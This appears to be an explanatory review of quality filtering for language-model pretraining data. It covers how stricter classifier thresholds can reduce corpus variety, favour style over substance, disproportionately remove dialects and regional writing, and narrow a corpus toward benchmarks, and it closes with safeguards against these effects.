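Keeping the top 10% of documents by score raises the average true value by 0.88 standard deviations, half of what a perfect score would achieve. Only about a third of the documents kept are in the top 10% by true value. Keeping the top 1% raises the average by 1.33 standard deviations, 0.46 more, but leaves a corpus one tenth as large as the top 10%. The score also becomes less informative as the filter tightens, because the remaining documents have similar scores but still differ a lot in true value.

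However, in this model, making the filter stricter never lowers the average true value of the documents kept, though the gains get smaller and smaller. If a stricter filter makes a real language model worse, the cause must be something these assumptions leave out. The smaller corpus may force training to repeat pages, or it may lack variety, which an average over separate documents can't capture. Bad documents may also be concentrated among those with the highest scores.

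Suppose one page in 200 is machine-generated filler full of phrases that the classifier scores highly. Its true value is two standard deviations below average, but all of it scores in the top 1%. The filler then makes up 5% of the top tenth and half of the top hundredth. The average true value is 0.74 for the top 10% and −0.28 for the top 1%, so the stricter filter leaves a worse corpus than no filtering.

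### When stricter filtering lowered scores

In *An Empirical Exploration in Quality Filtering of Text Data*, Leo Gao looked for such a reversal, using GPT-3's randomised filter and a classifier like the one from *The Pile*. Gao made six training sets from Common Crawl by discarding between 41% and 93% of documents. Each set contained 40 gigabytes of text, so stricter filtering required more raw crawl but didn't cause extra repetition. Gao then trained a 1.3-billion-parameter model on each set and tested it on 13 tasks.

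Average accuracy rose at first and then fell as the filter tightened. Several tasks were too noisy to show a trend, but most of the others followed the same pattern, and the strictest filter was almost never the best. GPT-3's filter discarded about 98.7% of documents, more than any of these filters did.

Gao attributes the decline to Goodhart's law, suggesting that a strict filter keeps documents that only superficially resemble good text. In the bell-curve model, that effect can shrink the gains but can't reverse them. A second experiment suggests that filtering reduced variety. Gao trained another classifier to recognise text resembling books and applied it to the filtered sets. The share of book-like text stayed roughly level until the filter discarded about 60% of documents, then dropped sharply, whereas it should have risen if the filter selected good writing of every kind. Text resembling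 medical abstracts began to disappear earlier.

Later studies have only partly reproduced the reversal. In Nait Saada and colleagues' experiments, stricter filters mostly kept raising ARC-easy accuracy. They also filtered twice, first using OpenOrca as the reference set to select the top 20% of a web corpus, then using that selection as the reference set for a second classifier and keeping the top 1%. A model trained on the second selection reached 53.8% accuracy, compared with 50.1% for a model trained on the first, and neither model repeated any text during training.

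The choice of tests may explain much of the disagreement. Strict filtering can improve a score on school science questions while removing text that other tasks need, and Gao averaged over 13 tasks. The reference set probably matters too. Gao trained the classifier on pages shared on Reddit, which did poorly as a reference set in *DataComp-LM*, and a weaker proxy brings less benefit to offset the lost variety. Gao also trained only one model per setting, so where the peak falls is uncertain.

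Nait Saada and colleagues had success with the top 1%, but they advise developers to use quality filters to remove bad text at scale, not to pick out a tiny "golden" subset. Mohri and colleagues go further and argue that even the bad text becomes useful with enough compute. However, their claim is about very long training runs, and Gao's reversal appeared in short ones.

### Style mistaken for quality

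A classifier can rank documents by how they are written instead of by what a model could learn from them. In *Prior-based Noisy Text Data Filtering*, the question-and-answer classifier gave a news article a low score. In Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz's test, rewriting pages in the style of Wikipedia raised their educational scores.

In *Whose Language Counts as High Quality?*, Gururangan, Card and colleagues (2022) compared a quality filter's scores with human judgments of writing. They rebuilt GPT-3's filter from its published description, using Wikipedia, books and pages shared on Reddit as the reference set. Their version distinguished reference text from ordinary web text 91.7% of the time. They then applied it to several kinds of writing that already had ratings or awards.

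Articles from reliable and unreliable news outlets had almost the same distribution of quality scores. For 12,100 essays from TOEFL, an English exam for non-native speakers, the quality score had a correlation of only 0.12 with the examiners' marks. The score varied far more with the essay question. On a scale of 100, essays about whether advertisements exaggerate scored about 67 points higher than essays on the baseline question, while essays with high marks scored only about 8 points higher than those with low marks. Pulitzer-winning poetry and plays scored lower than Pulitzer-winning fiction and non-fiction, and even lower than fan fiction.

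The researchers also measured how particular features affected the scores of 10,000 opinion pieces from school newspapers. Pieces about a presidential election scored 35 points higher than pieces about food, and doubling a piece's length added 9 points. Using "I", "we" or "you" lowered the score by 5 points.

Even if the filter ranks real essays badly, it may still work well for its main purpose, which is to remove menus, spam and broken pages. The news test is also fairly rough, because an unreliable outlet can publish many accurate articles. But once the obvious junk is gone, a score like this largely reflects subject and style, so tightening the threshold selects more strongly for both.

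The direction of a style bias depends on how the developer builds the classifier. Gururangan and colleagues' classifier scored longer documents higher, while Nait Saada and colleagues' OpenOrca classifier scored them lower. Even filters built from the same reference set can rank text differently. *AboutMe* (Lucy, Gururangan and colleagues, 2024) describes one filter that classifies pages by their resemblance to Wikipedia and another that measures how well a small language model trained on Wikipedia predicts them. The filters' rankings of 50 topics correlated at only 0.38.

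Style can also make a classifier look more general than it is. *Toward Cross-Lingual Quality Classifiers for Multilingual Pretraining Data Selection* found that classifiers trained on some languages worked on others, but couldn't determine whether the classifiers had learned an abstract idea of quality or only formatting shared across languages, such as Wikipedia's markup.

### Whose writing disappears?

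Writing style varies with where people live, what work they do and which variety of a language they use. A filter that selects for style can therefore remove some groups' writing more often than others', even if the documents aren't labeled by group.

Gururangan and colleagues tested this with 910,000 articles from 1,410 US high school newspapers. Schools in urban areas with more graduates and more expensive homes had higher average scores. Each factor had a modest effect with the others held constant. A school in a fully urban county scored about 7 points higher than one in a fully rural county, and doubling local home values added 1 point. But these effects can add up, and the researchers' figures imply a gap of about 11 points between a fully rural area where 20% of adults have degrees and homes cost $100,000 and a fully urban one where 60% have degrees and homes cost $400,000.

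All the factors together explained only 14% of the variation between schools. The sample also included only newspapers that used one website template, and school news is a narrow kind of writing.

Lucy and colleagues studied a much wider range of authors by collecting 10.3 million websites with an "about" page. They identified the creators' interests, occupations and locations from those pages, then applied ten quality and language filters to another page from each site. Removing the 10% of pages that scored lowest on their version of GPT-3's filter removed 33% of pages by home inspectors, while keeping only the top 10% kept 38% of pages by news correspondents. Pages linked to less prestigious occupations tended to score lower on quality, although the relationship was weak.

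Filters meant to select English text removed English pages from some regions more often than from others. One language identifier removed pages linked to Eastern Asia 2.4 times as often as pages linked to Northern Europe. It sometimes mistook names of people, places and products for another language, and some pages contained a translation alongside the English. All four language identifiers still gave Asian pages the lowest scores after the researchers accounted for topic and length.

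Contrary to expectations, pages by individuals survived filtering more often than pages by organisations, and a country's scores were not significantly related to its GDP. Topic usually had a stronger effect than location or type of author, so some of the social differences may arise because filters favour particular subjects.

#### Dialects

The clearest evidence about dialects comes from C4's list of banned words, which was originally compiled to keep a search engine from suggesting offensive terms. Dodge, Sap and colleagues (2021), in *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora*, used a classifier trained on tweets to estimate each document's dialect. The list removed 42% of documents in African American English and 32% of those in Hispanic-aligned English, but only 6.2% of those in White-aligned English.

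Many of the removed documents weren't obscene. Dodge and colleagues grouped a sample of 100,000 by content, and only 31% fell into largely sexual groups. Other groups covered medicine, science and law. In a small hand-checked sample, 22% of removed documents that mentioned "lesbian" and 36% of those that mentioned "gay" were neither offensive nor sexual. Most documents in that sample were offensive or sexual, but the list also removed discussions of subjects such as same-sex marriage. The researchers recommend against using word lists to filter web text.

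In *Data Caricatures*, Deas, Vente and colleagues (2025) applied the same dialect classifier to newer corpora. They call the dialect it detects African American Language. It has its own grammar, in which "he be driving" means that he drives habitually.

| Corpus | Documents classified as African American Language |
|---|---|
| RedPajama-v2, lightly filtered | 0.18% |
| RefinedWeb | 0.12% |
| C4 without the word list | 0.11% |
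| C4 | 0.07% |
| FineWeb | 0.03% |
| DCLM | 0.01% |
| FineWeb-Edu | 0.0009% |

The share of documents classified as African American Language in FineWeb-Edu is about one thirtieth of the share in its parent corpus, FineWeb. Deas and colleagues also ran 16 automatic filters on documents from RedPajama-v2, and 13 gave lower scores to documents classified as African American Language than to those classified as White Mainstream English.

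The dialect labels are unreliable, though. Three native speakers checked a sample of the C4 documents and found features of African American Language in only 45% of those with a probability just above one half, and in only 23% of those with a probability of at least 0.9. Many of the others were lists of search terms or musicians' names. The filter experiment used documents with a probability of at least 0.8, so some of the 13 filters may have been giving low scores to junk. The documents labelled as African American Language were also shorter on average, which could lower some scores.

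A corpus that kept more of these documents wouldn't necessarily represent the dialect well. The native speakers judged that about half of the C4 texts with its features probably didn't come from native speakers. Some were song lyrics, and others were advertisements by companies imitating the dialect. Deas and colleagues conclude that the choice of sources may matter more than the filters, because natural conversation is rare on the web.

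#### Does removal harm the model?

These studies measure what filters remove, but none of them trains a language model with and without the removed text. Xu, Pathak and colleagues (2021) did test a model in *Detoxifying Language Models Risks Marginalizing Minority Voices*, but they changed it after pretraining. They applied several methods for reducing toxicity to GPT-2, including further training on harmless text, and measured its perplexity on harmless tweets. One method multiplied perplexity by 2.1 on tweets in White-aligned English and by 4.3 on tweets that mentioned minority identities. With another method, whose strength could be adjusted, the ratio of GPT-2's perplexity on African American English to its perplexity on White-aligned English rose from about 3 before treatment to almost 400 at the strongest setting.

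The training labels appear to be the cause. Annotators who don't know the dialect often mark it as toxic, and many abusive comments mention minority groups, so a classifier learns to associate both with abuse. A toxicity filter trained on similar comments would probably make the same mistakes when choosing pretraining documents. The size of the harm could differ greatly, however, because removing a few documents is a milder intervention than steering a model away from a dialect.

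Excluding people's writing doesn't always harm them. Lucy and colleagues point out that some website owners may not want companies to train on their writing, and Deas and colleagues warn that collecting more text from a community without its consent could harm its privacy.

#### Languages

Filters can also discard whole languages. *Prior-based Noisy Text Data Filtering* describes a filter that removes documents whose word frequencies are unusual for the corpus. When its developers added Chinese text equal to 1% of an English corpus, the filter marked nearly all the Chinese as noise. It began to accept Chinese once the added text exceeded 20%. The developers consider this an advantage, because a model can't learn a language from very little text. But anyone who wants some coverage of many languages would need to filter each one separately.

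Checking a quality filter is also harder in languages with few benchmarks. For many of these languages, *Adapting English Quality Classifiers for Multilingual LLM Pretraining Data Selection* tested whether its classifiers scored synthetic encyclopedia-like text higher than ordinary web pages. A classifier that had learned only to recognise encyclopedic style would pass that test.

### How benchmarks narrow the corpus

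Developers usually keep a filter if it raises benchmark scores, so the choice of benchmarks gradually determines what the corpus contains. Wettig and colleagues found that very different mixtures suit MMLU and HellaSwag, so a developer who used only one of them would probably cut text that helps with the other. A filter can also remove text that supports abilities no benchmark measures, and the scores would not show the loss.

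Tuning a corpus to a proxy for quality could make a model worse at creative writing, and multiple-choice tests such as MMLU, ARC and HellaSwag can't detect that. In Wettig and colleagues' figures, the DCLM classifier kept far more creative writing than either FineWeb-Edu's rater or the mixture tuned for MMLU and HellaSwag. All of Longpre and colleagues' quality filters lowered scores on questions about books. These results show a risk to literary text, but they don't measure how well the models write.

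Filtering can also remove rare facts entirely. Suppose ten pages in a pool mention some fact, and the filter keeps or drops each page independently. If it keeps 10% of pages, there is a 35% chance that all ten disappear. If it keeps 1%, the chance is 90%. A fact on 10,000 pages would easily survive either filter. Tests based on school and university subjects mostly cover such common facts, so their scores would change little. The real odds of losing a rare fact depend on how highly the classifier scores the kind of page on which it appears.

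In *Gaperon*, Godey, Antoun and colleagues (2025) tried to avoid tuning their corpus to benchmarks. They built a classifier to select clear, accurate and well-organised writing rather than text with educational value, and trained French and English models with up to 24 billion parameters on 2 to 4 trillion tokens. The models scored below most leading models of similar size on benchmarks. But when a language model judged how well they continued ordinary passages, the versions trained mainly on the selected text tended to beat their competitors in both languages.

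This suggests that benchmark scores and writing quality can move in opposite directions, though the evidence is weaker than it looks because the competing models differed in much more than their filters, and a language model's rating of a text is another proxy. In a controlled test with 1.5-billion-parameter models, those trained on the top 10% of pages ranked by Godey and colleagues' classifier did about as well on five English benchmarks as those trained on FineWeb-Edu. The filter may therefore not be the main reason for the low scores.

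Godey and colleagues also found a way that filters can raise benchmark scores without improving the model. They searched existing training data for leaked benchmark questions and found that neural quality classifiers tend to rate these very highly. Filtering with such classifiers therefore makes leaked questions more common in the training data. *DataComp-LM* found no sign that leaks explained its gains on MMLU or HellaSwag, so the problem probably varies with the corpus and the benchmark.

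To test the effect of leaked benchmark data, Godey and colleagues continued training models on a mixture that included benchmark test sets. Scores rose to competitive levels, even on benchmarks that weren't in the mixture, while the quality of the models' writing fell moderately. But even when test questions made up 75% of the mixture, the models beat other open models by only a modest margin.

### Safeguards

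The easiest safeguard is to inspect the corpus before training on it. In Gao's experiment, the share of book-like text began to fall as the filter tightened, but scores on LAMBADA, a test based on novels, did not fall until the filter had discarded roughly another 20% of the pool. A developer who tracks the shares of several kinds of text while tightening the filter could therefore notice the loss early. This requires a reliable label for each kind of text, and some labels, such as the one for African American Language, are unreliable.

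Held-out tasks can reveal narrowing that the main benchmarks miss, as they did for Mizrahi and colleagues' benchmark-targeted selection, but they need to differ in kind from the tasks used for tuning. Godey and colleagues' models improved even on benchmarks left out of their training mixture while the models' writing got worse, so another set of multiple-choice questions may miss such a decline. It also helps to test how well a model predicts many kinds of held-out text. This test revealed the narrowing in Wettig and colleagues' FineWeb-Edu model, even though that model had a better benchmark average.

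Drawing part of the corpus at random limits how far any proxy can distort it. If half the training text is a random sample, every kind of document keeps at least half its natural share, whatever the classifier's biases. In the bell-curve model, combining that random half with the top 10% gives an average true value of 0.44, compared with 0.88 for the top 10% alone, so the protection halves the apparent gain. AutoData's best program for benchmark scores used a half-random mix, although its lead was within the noise. A tiny random share is probably not enough, since accuracy fell under Gao's strictest filter even though it still kept about one in 256 of the pages with a score of zero.

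Separate thresholds for each topic and format, so that a forum thread is ranked only against similar threads, have the best experimental support. When Wettig and colleagues combined them with their tuned mixture, the average benchmark score with FineWeb-Edu's rater rose by two points. Scores on HellaSwag and PIQA, which had been worse with the filter than with random selection, rose above the random baseline. The experiment changed the thresholds and the mixture together, so some of the improvement probably came from adding text that suits those tests.

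Per-topic thresholds should also reduce the social differences that Lucy and colleagues found, since topic strongly affected the scores. But they wouldn't remove biases within a topic. A classifier that marks down a minority dialect would still rank a restaurant review in that dialect below similar reviews in mainstream English.
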